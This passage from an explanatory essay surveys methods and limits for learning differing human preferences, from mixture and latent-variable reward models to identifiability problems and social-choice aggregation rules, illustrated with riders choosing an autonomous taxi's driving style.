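They use the Plackett-Luce model, in which a person picks a favourite from all the options, then a favourite from the rest, and so on, with the exponential formula giving the chances at each pick. With β = 10, A would rank the styles Brisk, Balanced, Cautious about 64% of the time, and B only 3% of the time. The chance of seeing a ranking from an unknown person is

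P(ranking) = α₁P(ranking | w₁) + α₂P(ranking | w₂) + …

where α₁ is the share of answers that come from the first reward, and so on. The software learns the shares and the weights together.

Rankings have to be fairly long for this to work reliably. Myers and colleagues extend an earlier result by Zhao, Piech and Xia to show that, with unlimited data, rankings of n options are enough to recover M rewards if

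M ≤ ⌊(n − 2)/2⌋!

The brackets mean rounding down, and the exclamation mark means multiplying all the whole numbers from 1 up to the number before it. Rankings of four or five options are guaranteed to work for only one reward. Six options are enough for two rewards, and eight are enough for up to six. Shorter rankings may sometimes work, but the result does not guarantee it. Six clips can be ordered in 720 ways, so each ranking carries far more information than a comparison, but it also takes the person much longer.

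Myers and colleagues simulated 100 pairs of people with different weights, and each pair answered 15 six-item rankings. A model with two rewards became more accurate as it received more answers. A model with one reward did not improve in the typical case, and its average error grew, mostly because of pairs whose weights were far apart.

In two studies that followed, 24 people ranked spacecraft landings and 26 people, in pairs, ranked clips of a robot putting a banana on one of three shelves. The software had no information about who gave each ranking. In both studies, it learned faster when it chose questions by information gain than when it chose them at random. For the landings, 9 or 10 questions chosen this way worked as well as 15 random ones. For the shelves, it needed about 10% fewer questions.

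The shelf study involved real differences in taste. In the landing study, Myers and colleagues created the differences by telling people either to land softly or to stay in the air. Both studies measured how well the software predicted further rankings, not whether people liked what the robot would do with the learned rewards.

In such a model, one person can also belong to different groups at different times. Myers and colleagues mention a usually timid driver who becomes more aggressive when in a hurry. That driver's answers would come from two rewards, so a system that permanently assigned the driver to one would sometimes be wrong.

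### A hidden variable for each person

People may differ by degrees instead of falling into types. Variational preference learning, introduced by Poddar and colleagues, describes each person by a short list of numbers, z, which can take any value. A neural network called an encoder estimates z as a probability distribution from several of the person's comparisons. A second network uses z to predict how much that person would like a given option, and the Bradley-Terry model turns those predictions into the probability of choosing each option.

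The two networks train together to predict people's answers, with a penalty for estimates of z that stray far from a common bell curve. This curve serves the same purpose as the population distribution in a hierarchical model. One policy then learns to act for every value of z. When a new rider answers a few questions, the encoder estimates their z, and the car drives accordingly without retraining.

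Comparisons determine only differences in reward, and Poddar and colleagues found that the learned rewards for different values of z could differ wildly in size, which is a problem when training one policy for everyone. They replaced each reward with the average probability that the person would prefer that situation to others in the data, which is always between 0 and 1. This is a Borda count for one person. It keeps each person's own order of situations, so it doesn't blend people. But it puts everyone on the same scale by construction, so the shared scale is not evidence that their gains and losses are equal.

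In a simulated maze where people wanted different destinations, the pooled reward produced a policy that went to the wrong place for all of them. When most people agreed, the pooled reward followed the majority. Variational preference learning reached the right destination about as often as a system that knew each person's goal, and choosing the questions carefully halved the number of answers it needed. On a set of chatbot responses with two types of user, variational preference learning predicted 75% of choices correctly, compared with 50% for pooling. With four types, it predicted 61% correctly, compared with 53%. Poddar and colleagues generated all of these preferences artificially, because large datasets of real disagreement did not exist.

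The method can also fail without any obvious sign. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that when data are sparse and the reward network is powerful, the network can learn to ignore z. The system then applies one pooled model to everyone, including people with minority preferences, even though it still has the components for personalising.

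In their experiments, they reversed every answer a simulated user had given, which creates a user with exactly opposite tastes. A working encoder moved z to roughly the mirror-image position, while a failed one gave both users the same z. Training the encoder to produce the mirror image reduced the failures. A designer could run the same check on A's answers before trusting a system that is supposed to adapt to A.

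In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) saw the same failure in simulated control tasks with long sequences of actions. Their alternative, P3L, can use anonymous comparisons. It represents each clip as a list of numbers, subtracts the rejected clip's numbers from the chosen clip's, and finds the main directions in which these differences vary. It then uses a few answers from a new user to weight each direction.

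P3L doesn't contradict the result about rankings, because it doesn't try to work out which groups exist or how large they are. It uses the anonymous data only to find the directions, then uses the new user's own answers to place that user along them. Kalra and colleagues tested it on tasks that included a simulated highway with rewards for speed, keeping right and avoiding collisions. They report that its predictions were more accurate than those of variational preference learning and that it took much less computation to train.

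### PREC: a few rewards for many people

A robot maker may not want a policy that can vary without limit, because it has to validate whatever it releases. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, designed PREC for this situation. It learns a small, fixed number of rewards in six steps:

1. Each user labels short clips of the robot as good or bad. Different users label different clips.
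2. A neural network called the shared encoder trains on everyone's clips, without the labels, to predict how the robot's state will change from one moment to the next. It learns to summarise behaviour as a list of numbers, and then stays fixed.
3. Each group gets a decoder, a small network that turns those numbers into a reward. The higher a clip's average reward, the more likely a member of the group is to label it good.
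4. The software assigns each user to the group whose decoder best explains their labels.
5. Each decoder trains again, counting its own members' labels fully and everyone else's at 5%.
6. After eight rounds of steps 4 and 5, the robot learns one policy for each group from recorded behaviour.

The encoder can learn from everybody because the robot's physics is the same for all users, and labelling mistakes cannot affect it. Step 5 is the "leaky" part. Without the 5%, a decoder with only two or three users might fit their mistakes, which would make the next round of assignments worse. Kim and colleagues prove that a particular measure of fit never falls as the two steps are repeated, and that it eventually levels off. As with ordinary expectation-maximisation, this does not guarantee the best grouping.

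They tested PREC on four simulated bodies that run, hop or walk, with 30 simulated users in each test. The tests involved no real people or physical robots. Each user had three weights, summing to 1, for features such as energy efficiency, stable posture and regular gait. The user labelled a clip good if its weighted score was above 0.5.

In the first test, each user labelled 50 clips. Kim and colleagues used two scores to compare the groups with the users' true weights. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when users are closer to their own group than to the next nearest group. The Calinski-Harabasz index, shown in brackets below, compares the spread between groups with the spread inside them, and a higher value is better.

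| Number of groups | Random groups | Fit a network to each user, then group | Estimate each user's weights, then group | PREC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 (1.5) | 0.38 (159) | 0.62 (379) | **0.64 (406)** |
| 3 | −0.08 (1.4) | 0.32 (121) | 0.53 (304) | **0.61 (411)** |
| 5 | −0.22 (0.9) | 0.12 (81) | 0.27 (187) | **0.54 (383)** |

The method that estimates each user's weights was given the three features the users cared about, and PREC was not. Even with this advantage, it performed almost as well as PREC only when there were two groups. With five groups, small differences between users matter more, and 50 labels are too few to estimate each user's weights accurately from that user's labels alone. PREC can use labels from similar users while it is still identifying which users are similar.

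The second test measured how well the resulting policies served people. Users labelled 50 clips for two of the bodies and 100 for the other two. Kim and colleagues calculated the average score across users, the average for the worst-off 30%, and the geometric mean, which falls when scores are unequal. With accurate labels, PREC with three or five groups beat pooling, training one model per person, and an adapted version of variational preference learning on all three measures for every body. Most of this advantage remained when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels.

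PREC's two distinctive parts, the leak and the shared encoder, both helped, but the benefit varied by task. For the two-legged walker, the worst-off group scored 0.481 with the full method, 0.364 without the leak, and 0.188 without either part. For the running "half-cheetah", the corresponding scores were 0.574, 0.565 and 0.555. For the four-legged "ant", the worst-off group scored only 0.165 with the full method, compared with an average of 0.468, so grouping doesn't ensure that everyone gets a good policy.

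PREC's advantage also depends on how many labels each person gives. On the hopping body, it did much better than both pooling and one model per person when users gave 10 to 50 labels each. With 500 labels each, one model per person had the best average and geometric mean. A passenger would probably not label 500 clips, but a driver who corrects the same car every day for a year might supply as much information.

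The simulated users all used the same cutoff between good and bad, which real users would not. A strict person and a lenient person with identical weights would label many clips differently, so PREC might put them in separate groups and mistake a difference in strictness for one in taste. Comparisons avoid this problem because both people would still prefer the same clip.

### How many groups, and what happens to small ones

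In PREC, the robot maker sets the number of groups. The method of Myers and colleagues also needs this number in advance, and they suggest trying several to see which works best. A designer could check how well each version predicts answers that weren't used to fit it.

The right number of groups depends on how many different behaviours people want, which can be smaller than the number of tastes. With the three driving styles, two groups serve A, B and C as well as three would, because B and C both want Cautious. If the designer later adds the Roomy and Smooth rides, B and C would want different rides on some trips, and a third group could be worthwhile.

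Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a small group needs its own reward. Suppose 2% of riders are like A and the rest are like B. A single reward that always predicts "Cautious" is right about 86% of the time. Adding a group for A raises this only to 88%, which a designer could easily dismiss, but it raises accuracy for riders like A from 5% to 95%. The designer would see the problem by measuring accuracy for each rider and looking at the lowest scores.

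The small group also has to be in the data. A random sample of 30 people has a 55% chance of containing nobody from a 2% minority, and no method can learn the reward of people who were never asked. A designer who suspects that some riders, such as those prone to motion sickness, have unusual needs should recruit them deliberately.

PREC's leak is a further risk for minorities. With a 5% leak, outsiders supply about 9% of the weight when the decoder trains for a group of 10 out of 30 users, 31% for a group of 3, and 59% for a single user with a group of their own. Their weight depends on the group's share of the population, not its size. In a fleet of 10,000, a group of 100 has plenty of its own labels and hardly needs the leak's protection, but outsiders would still supply 83% of the weight. This would blend the minority back into the majority, so a designer with a large fleet should make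 the leak much smaller.

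## What can people's choices not reveal?

Even with unlimited answers from A, B and C, a designer would not know everything about what these people want. Two different sets of preferences can lead to the same choices, and the designer then cannot tell them apart by collecting more choices of the same kind. Statisticians call such preferences unidentifiable. Asking another kind of question sometimes distinguishes them, but in other cases the designer has to make an assumption about which preferences people have.

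### How strongly a person cares

Suppose we double all of A's weights, from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (1.4, 0.4, 0.2). Every style's score doubles, so A still ranks Brisk first, Balanced second and Cautious third. If A never makes mistakes, A's choices stay the same under this or any other positive multiplier. We make the weights sum to 1 by convention, so their total doesn't measure how much A cares. B could care ten times as much about the ride as A does and still give the same answers as if B cared only as much as A.

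How often people make mistakes does not reveal how much they care about the difference between two options, even though they make more mistakes when they care less. In the Bradley-Terry model, only the product β(R₁ − R₂) affects the answers. A picks Brisk over Cautious 95% of the time if β is 10 and the gap in reward is 0.30, and also if β is 5 and the gap is 0.60. The designer can estimate β from repeated questions only after fixing the size of the weights. If B's answers are less consistent than A's, B may care less about the ride, or may have paid less attention to the clips.

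This matters when the designer weighs A's gain against B's loss, but not to a passenger riding alone, who gets the same ride either way.

Comparisons also don't determine the zero point of a reward, and the choice of zero can change which driving style worst-case planning selects, as in the earlier example. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards give a ranking that doesn't depend on such arbitrary choices.

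Comparisons also can't, on their own, rank options they don't connect. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a Bradley-Terry fit is limited to the range of options people compared. Suppose riders compare city clips only with city clips and motorway clips only with motorway clips, and the model gives each clip its own score. The designer then can't tell whether riders prefer a good city ride to a poor motorway one. A few comparisons between the two groups would fix this. Scoring every clip by the same weighted sum of speed, safety and comfort would also work, but only if riders weigh these the same way on both kinds of road.

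### Firm disagreement or wavering

Suppose 70% of the answers to "Brisk or Cautious?" favour Brisk, and nobody recorded who gave which answer. Saravanan and colleagues worked out exactly what the designer can learn from this. They use three numbers:

- μ is the average lean, counting Brisk as +1, Cautious as −1 and no preference as 0. Here it is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.
- τ is lasting disagreement between people, as defined earlier.
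- α is the share of answers that would have been "no preference" if the form had allowed it.

The anonymous answers determine μ. They leave τ and α free to take any values, from zero up, that satisfy

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

If μ is 0.4, α can be any value up to 0.6, and τ can be any value up to 0.84 − α. The table shows the four extreme cases.

| What is going on | Two strangers disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees | Would press "no preference" |
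|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks Brisk 70% of the time | 42% | 42% | 0% |
| 70% always pick Brisk, 30% always pick Cautious | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% always pick Brisk, 60% never have a preference | 42% | 30% | 60% |
| Everyone prefers Brisk 40% of the time and has no preference otherwise | 42% | 42% | 60% |

In the first case, Brisk is a reasonable choice for everybody, but in the second, each rider needs their own style. Anonymous answers look the same in all four cases, so the designer must repeat questions and offer a "no preference" button to tell the cases apart.

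The theorem assumes that people with no preference are equally likely to pick either option, which is the most favourable assumption. If they tended to pick whichever clip came first, the answers would not even determine μ.

A small amount of extra data can be enough. Saravanan and colleagues simulated a designer who must decide whether to average out the noise, personalise, or ask more. With only 512 anonymous answers per question, the decisions were little better than guesses. Adding at most 64 repeated pairs and 64 answers that allowed "no preference" made them reliable. A designer could therefore collect most answers anonymously and repeat questions with a small group.

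The theorem treats each question separately, but patterns across questions can reveal more. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives an example from a snack experiment. KitKat beat M&M's in 84% of choices, M&M's beat Fruit Snacks in 58%, and KitKat beat Fruit Snacks in 61%. If everyone shared one set of scores, the last figure would have to be above 84%, because the gap between KitKat and Fruit Snacks would include both of the other gaps. But the figures could arise without anyone making a mistake if 39% of people like Fruit Snacks best and most of the rest like them least.

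A researcher could easily read the same figures to mean that KitKat and Fruit Snacks are hard to compare. In the two experiments that Si re-analysed, differences in taste explained the data better than difficulty did. But shares of 90%, 90% and 60% on those three questions would point to difficulty, because differing tastes alone could not produce them. A designer can run this check on driving clips without identifying anyone, as long as people compare the same three rides in every pairing.

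### Linking answers to people

A designer can learn more by recording which answers came from the same person, even without knowing who that person is. If A, B and C answer equally often with β = 10, about 40% of answers to "Brisk or Cautious?" choose Brisk. If all riders were alike, a rider asked twice would choose Brisk both times in 16% of cases. With these three riders the figure is 31%, because A almost always chooses Brisk.

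Shirali and colleagues use pairs of answers like these to estimate how much people's rewards vary, then correct the pooled fit for that variation. The two answers can be to different questions while the software is learning how answers are related. The correction is only approximate. In their simulation, it moved the learned policy closer to the one with the best average reward, but not all the way.

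They also give an exact method, which needs one person of each type to answer every question. The designer keeps only the unanimous answers. With β = 10, A, B and C all say "Brisk" 1.4% of the time and all say "Cautious" 3.7% of the time. The ratio is 0.37, and under the Bradley-Terry model

ln(0.37) = β × (sum of the three differences in reward) = 10 × (0.30 − 0.20 − 0.20) = −1

Dividing by 3β gives −0.033, which equals Brisk's average score minus Cautious's. The method discards about 95% of the questions in this example because they produce no unanimous answer. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any method of this kind that trains the policy directly and is sure to find the best policy with enough data must discard every disagreement. The designer can use all the data by fitting a reward to each type and averaging the rewards.

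In an experiment on chatbot responses, simulated users preferred long, short or medium-length text. The reward learned with the unanimous method agreed with the true average reward in 93.9% of test cases, compared with 89.6% for ordinary pooling.

### Throwing away unclear answers

*DriveJudge* also removed pairs of clips with no clear winner, because forcing a choice would add noise to both testing and training. This cut the test set from 1,166 pairs to 862 and the training set from 4,564 to 3,597.

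That is a good reason if riders have no preference. But GPT-4, a language model, produced the original labels, and people checked them. One label per pair can't show whether riders would be indifferent or firmly split. Creeping forward and waiting may both be safe, yet a hurried passenger and a nervous one could care a lot about which the car does. To learn how riders differ, it would be better to keep such pairs and show them to several people, with a "no preference" button.

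### Asking about one ride at a time

The two fixed standards in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, such as "acceptable" and "excellent" for a car ride, are called anchors. Let t₁ and t₂ be the rewards at which a ride meets each standard. If rewards follow a bell curve, the designer can convert the two shares of "yes" answers into positions on a standard bell curve, z₁ and z₂, and solve for the ride's average reward m and spread s:

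s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and m = t₁ + s·z₁

Suppose we set "acceptable" at 0.5 and "excellent" at 0.7. If 69% of answers call a ride acceptable and 31% call it excellent, then z₁ is 0.5 and z₂ is −0.5, so the average is 0.6 and the spread is 0.2. If 98% call a second ride acceptable and 2% call it excellent, its average is also 0.6, but its spread is only 0.05. In a direct comparison, each ride would get half the answers, even though 31% of answers rate the first ride below acceptable and only 2% rate the second that low.

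Anchors also set a zero and a unit, which comparisons lack. But anchors put A and B on a common scale only if both mean the same thing by "acceptable", and a strict rater and a lenient one do not. The spread also mixes differences between riders with changes in a single rider's answers, so anchors can't replace asking each rider the same question more than once. In the experiments, the labels came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges.

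### Values or mistakes

If B drives Brisk, B may like speed, or may want a wide safety margin but judge gaps badly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

They divide the explanation of behaviour into a reward R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which is how the person turns wants into actions. The software sees only the resulting policy, p(R). For any reward whatsoever, some planner would produce the behaviour the software has observed. Three extreme explanations fit everything B does:

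- B wants nothing, and would drive this way whatever the reward.
- B's only goal at each moment is to do exactly what B then does.
- B wants to avoid doing exactly that, and always chooses the worst action by this standard.

More recordings cannot rule these out, because the proof already assumes that the software knows what B would do in every situation. Whatever policy the software chooses, B could have a reward under which that policy's regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

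Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the three extreme ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and show that these three are among the simplest. They argue that a sensible explanation is longer because it has to specify which of B's habits are mistakes and how large each mistake is.

This part of the argument is a conjecture and open to challenge. A sensible explanation could be long and still be the shortest way to generate B's behaviour. The same reasoning would also seem to imply that physicists can't use simplicity to separate the laws of nature from the universe's starting conditions.

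Even without the conjecture, simplicity is not enough to determine whether B wants safety or danger. If "B wants safety and is fairly good at achieving it" fits the data, so does "B wants danger and is so bad at achieving it that B stays safe". Reversing both the reward and the planner turns one explanation into the other, so the two are about equally simple.

People judge each other's motives all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which do not come from observing behaviour. Asking B "Was that a mistake?" also relies on a normative assumption, that B's own verdict counts. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's judgements of their own values can change with something as trivial as question order.

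### How much do modest assumptions help?

If we assume that people are reasonably good at getting what they want, we can rule out a B who wants danger. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether software could learn people's other biases. They assumed that people plan in the same way on similar tasks, and added either the assumption that people are close to optimal or a set of tasks where the software is given the person's goal.

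For a car, such a task might be to stop as close as possible to a painted line without crossing it. B's errors would show how badly B judges distance, and software could allow for that when learning from how B follows another car.

The results were mixed. Learning how people plan could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network that modelled the person's planning was inaccurate, and its errors outweighed the gains from learning. Shah and colleagues recommend combining data with existing knowledge of human biases. They also concede that people may have different biases on different tasks, so B, who misjudges painted lines, might not misjudge gaps in traffic.

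Another approach is to watch decisions that people make without knowing all the facts. In a model by Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, a person makes a yes-or-no decision and can be wrong in two ways. Say a driver sees a shape at the kerb and there is a chance q that a pedestrian is about to step out. Braking for nothing costs c, and failing to brake for a pedestrian costs 1 − c. The best rule is to brake whenever

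q ≥ c

In clear daylight q is 0 or 1, so every driver does the same thing and nobody can infer c. In fog, the designer can infer c from the value of q at which a driver starts to brake. A driver who brakes at q = 0.10 but not at 0.05 has a c between those values, and so treats hitting a pedestrian as 9 to 19 times as bad as a needless stop. The informative decisions are those near the driver's threshold, so if they are twice as common, the designer needs about half as many decisions in total for the same precision.

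Laidlaw and Russell prove that choices can reveal trade-offs exactly even for some flawed decision-makers, such as a driver who ignores some of the available information but makes the best use of the rest. Under an extra smoothness condition, the designer doesn't need to know what the driver ignores.

The method needs the designer to know q and the driver to judge it correctly from whatever information they use. Suppose a driver brakes once the chance of a pedestrian seems to reach 10%, when it is really 2%. Software that uses the true chance will infer that the driver treats a missed pedestrian as 49 times as bad as a needless stop, when the driver's own figure is 9. More generally, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, without further restrictions, behaviour does not jointly determine a person's rewards, beliefs and discounting of the future.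 Knowing one makes it easier to infer the others, so a designer could measure drivers' beliefs on a task with a known goal, or ask them to estimate the chances.

### When the model of choice is wrong

In the cases so far, the software's model of how people choose has left open several explanations of people's choices. A wrong model is worse, because it can rule out the true explanation. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that the standard models are wrong in most applications and that researchers had paid little attention to this problem.

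A missing feature is probably the hardest error to notice. Suppose the software measures speed and safety margin but not comfort. C prefers the Smooth ride to the Roomy one, and picks it 69% of the time with β = 10. The two rides have the same speed and Roomy has the larger safety margin, so the best fit to these answers gives safety margin a weight of −0.2, while C's true weight is +0.3. More answers to this question would only strengthen the false conclusion that C prefers a smaller safety margin. A negative weight on safety should make a designer suspicious, and asking C for a reason would reveal the missing feature, but a weight that was positive but too low might go unnoticed.

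A wrong β makes the software's estimates too confident or not confident enough, and contradictory answers don't cancel out as they should. Suppose β is really 3, and a passenger who is equally likely to be A, B or C answers "Brisk" once and "Cautious" once. The probability that the passenger is A should then be 31%, close to the initial 33%. Software that uses a β of 30 calculates 2%.

*Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming people are rational can produce a worse estimate of what they want than ignoring their behaviour. But with the right model of a person's irrationality, their mistakes provide extra information about what they want.

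Software can also be wrong about which options the person had. Suppose a car's menu offers only Balanced and Cautious, and the passenger picks Balanced. With β = 10, this should raise the probability of A from 33% to 55%, because A dislikes Cautious most. If the software incorrectly includes Brisk among the options, it treats the choice as a rejection of Brisk and lowers the probability of A to 23%, even though the passenger chose sensibly and β is correct.

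In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person had. Some wrong lists of options were very damaging, but under certain conditions a wrong list caused no expected regret. They suggest choosing the assumed list to limit the damage, and having the robot check with the person when a choice looks unrealistic. In a car, the simplest precaution is to store the options the person was offered along with their choice.

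How much detail software can infer also depends on what it assumes about people's errors. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still finding out what works best for them. If the software assumes only that the person's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero, it can infer their favourite action in each situation but, in general, nothing about how they rank the others. For example, a passenger who settles on Brisk doesn't show which style they would want if rain made Brisk unavailable. If the software assumes that people choose worse options less often, as the exponential formula does, it can estimate the whole reward, with an error that depends on how often the person visits each situation. The extra detail is only as reliable as that assumption.

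Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied whether small errors in the model of human behaviour cause only small errors in the inferred reward. They found that someone trying to mislead the software could construct a tiny bias in behaviour that makes the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, so a more accurate model gives a better guarantee. They checked this on simulated and human data.

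The weight on safety is hard to estimate from choices that nearly everyone makes the same way, because tiny errors can change the estimate substantially. Suppose a rider picks a safe ride over a near miss 99% of the time, and the other 1% are accidental slips that the model doesn't account for. With β = 10, the software infers a reward gap of 0.46. If the rider had picked the safe ride 99.99% of the time, it would infer 0.92. A difference of less than one percentage point in the rider's choices therefore doubles the apparent importance of avoiding the near miss.

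### Which limits does more data remove?

More answers to the same questions reduce chance error, but the designer still needs assumptions. In *Preference Identification*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017) imagine a person who always prefers the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1. An experimenter asks about more and more pairs, but never includes 0 or 1. However long the experiment lasts, some smooth-looking preference will fit every answer so far and still rank 0 above 1.

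If we assume that more of a good thing is always better, and the questions cover the whole range of options, the fitted preferences approach the true ones as people answer more questions. For a car, the assumption might be that a larger safety margin is better when nothing else changes. Numerical rewards are harder to recover, because a reward function can fit every answer without getting closer to the true one.

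Collecting different data can address several of the other limits. Repeating questions and offering a "no preference" button separates firm disagreement from wavering. Having people compare city clips with motorway clips links the scores for the two, and storing the menu shows which options the passenger had. Different data only partly solves the problem of missing features, because the designer has to think of a feature before measuring it.

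No number of choices will show whether A's gain matters more than B's loss, or which of B's habits are mistakes. The designer can use surveys to learn what people think about both questions, but still has to decide whose opinion counts.

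## How should differing trade-offs be combined into one design?

Suppose A, B and C share a taxi, and the designer knows all three sets of weights exactly. The car still has to drive in one style. An aggregation rule turns several people's preferences into one decision, and the common rules produce different decisions even in this small case.

| Rule | Brisk | Balanced | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
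| Add the scores | 1.86 | **1.99** | 1.96 |
| Maximise the lowest score | 0.53 | **0.63** | 0.47 |
| Multiply the scores | 0.229 | **0.291** | 0.261 |
| Stretch each person's scores to run from 0 to 1, then add | 1.00 | 1.88 | **2.00** |
| Majority vote on each pair | Loses to both | Beats Brisk | **Beats both** |

The designer stretches each person's scores so that their favourite style gets 1, their least favourite gets 0, and the third falls proportionally in between. The Balanced style then scores 0.53 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.75 for C.

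Balanced has the highest plain sum because, in moving to it from Cautious, A gains 0.16 while B and C together lose only 0.13. In a vote, the sizes of these gains and losses don't matter, so B and C outvote A.

### Comparing one person's gain with another's loss

Setting A's 0.16 against the others' 0.13 is an interpersonal comparison. Choices can't confirm it, because they fix neither the scale nor the zero point of A's scores. But changing either one can alter what the car does:

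| Rule | Original scores | A's scores plus 0.5 | A's scores halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Balanced | Balanced | Cautious |
| Lowest score | Balanced | Cautious | Brisk |
| Product | Balanced | Cautious | Balanced |
| Stretched sum | Cautious | Cautious | Cautious |
| Majority vote | Cautious | Cautious | Cautious |

The sum depends on differences between scores, so it needs a common unit but no common zero. The lowest-score rule depends on who is worse off, so it needs both. The product needs a meaningful zero for each person but no common unit. Stretching and voting need neither.

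The comparison doesn't have to be exact. If B and C count equally, Balanced has the highest weighted sum whenever A gets between 29% and 49% of the weight. Cautious wins below that range and Brisk wins above it. Equal weights give A 33%, but stretching in effect cuts that to 25%, because A's scores cover a wider range than the others'.

Whether such comparisons make sense depends on what the scores measure, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. If they measure felt pleasure, comparing A's with B's is hard to justify because each person can experience only their own. If they measure how far each person gets what they want, a designer can give everyone's best option the same top score and everyone's worst option the same bottom score, as stretching does. But then a rider who barely notices how the car drives has as much influence as one who gets badly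 sick. Measuring resources or abilities avoids some of these problems. For a taxi, that could mean comparing minutes of delay with minutes of nausea, although someone still has to decide how many minutes of one equal a minute of the other.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding

The best argument for adding scores comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain it without much mathematics. It has two premises:

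- Each person's ranking of risky prospects follows expected utility theory, and so does the group's. A gamble is then worth the average of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The conclusion is that the group's score must be a weighted sum of the individual scores.

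Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof compares two coin tosses that decide which fruit Ann and Bob get. Both like coconuts least. In the first toss, on heads Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry, and on tails both get coconuts. In the second, on heads Ann gets the apple and Bob gets a coconut, and on tails Ann gets a coconut and Bob gets the strawberry. Each person has a one-half chance of the better fruit in both tosses, so by the second premise the tosses are equally good.

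Now set the value of two coconuts at 0. By the first premise,

½V(apple, strawberry) = ½V(apple, coconut) + ½V(coconut, strawberry)

where V is the group's score for what Ann and Bob get. The value of the pair is therefore the sum of two parts. In each part only one person gets anything better than a coconut, so that part must follow that person's own utility, multiplied by some weight.

Adding is also convenient for engineers, because the car can plan as if it had one passenger with the group's average weights.

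Critics can reject either premise. In the first coin toss, Ann and Bob always end up equal, while in the second, one of them always ends up worse off. Someone who cares about equality may deny that the tosses are equally good, even though each person's chances are the same in both.

The theorem also leaves the weights open, so the designer cannot use it to decide whether A's share should be 25% or 33%. The economist Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's results have little ethical significance, because they only show how to represent a ranking in numbers, and those numbers need not measure well-being. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) answer this objection in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*. They start from a separate utilitarian ranking, which orders riskless options by the sum of people's utilities, and prove that anyone who accepts Harsanyi's conditions must rank outcomes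 by a weighted version of that sum.

A more practical difficulty for a car is that Harsanyi's utilities describe choices between gambles, while most driving studies ask people to choose between two definite clips. If A's scores are utilities in his sense, A should be indifferent between a certain Balanced ride and a gamble with a 53% chance of a Brisk ride and a 47% chance of a Cautious one. A designer who wants to rely on the theorem should ask A whether this is so.

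### Protecting the worst-off

Maximising the lowest score limits how badly anyone can fare under the design. The rule appeals to people who think that small comforts for many passengers can't justify a miserable ride for one.

Like the regret rule, though, it ignores how many people want each style. It can also favor people whose scores use a low scale over people who are really worse off. In the table, halving A's scores makes A look worst off and switches the car to Brisk.

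Multiplying people's scores is a compromise between these two rules. A given percentage gain counts the same for everyone, so a low score pulls the product down without deciding the result alone. For three people, the product is the cube of the geometric mean, the measure used to test PREC. Multiplying requires a defensible zero point, such as a ride so bad that the passenger would rather not travel. In the example, 0 is the bottom of the feature scales, and nobody has checked whether a ride scoring 0 would be equally bad for A and B.

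### Voting and Arrow's theorem

Voting avoids these problems with scales because it uses only rankings. Majority rule has a strong argument in its favor when there are only two options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that accepts any combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and breaks a tie in favor of an option when a voter shifts toward it.

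With three or more options, voting becomes harder. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no way of turning rankings into a group ranking meets all five of these conditions:

- It works for any combination of individual rankings.
- The group's ranking is complete and consistent, so if it puts X above Y and Y above Z, it puts X above Z.
- If everyone prefers X to Y, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how people rank X and Y.
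- No single person always decides.

Majority voting can break the second condition. Suppose three rides have speed, safety and comfort values of (0.9, 0.1, 0.5), (0.5, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.5, 0.9), and three riders each care about a different one of those features. The first ride beats the second by two votes to one, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, so the vote has no winner.

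That can't happen with Brisk, Balanced and Cautious, because all three operators see Balanced as the middle option and none ranks it last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such preferences single-peaked, meaning that the options lie along a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. With an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite then beats every other option. A designer can rely on this for a single slider from sporty to calm, but not for separate controls for speed, gaps and cornering.

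The Borda count, which pooling applies by accident, breaks the fourth condition instead, and so does stretching. Suppose the designer adds a Reckless style with values (1.0, 0.2, 0.2). It is nobody's favourite, but B and C dislike it so much that the gap between Balanced and Cautious shrinks on their stretched scales. Balanced now beats Cautious by 2.20 to 2.00, although nobody has changed their mind about either. Sen proved that Arrow's result still holds when the designer records how strongly each person prefers one option to another but can't compare those strengths between people.

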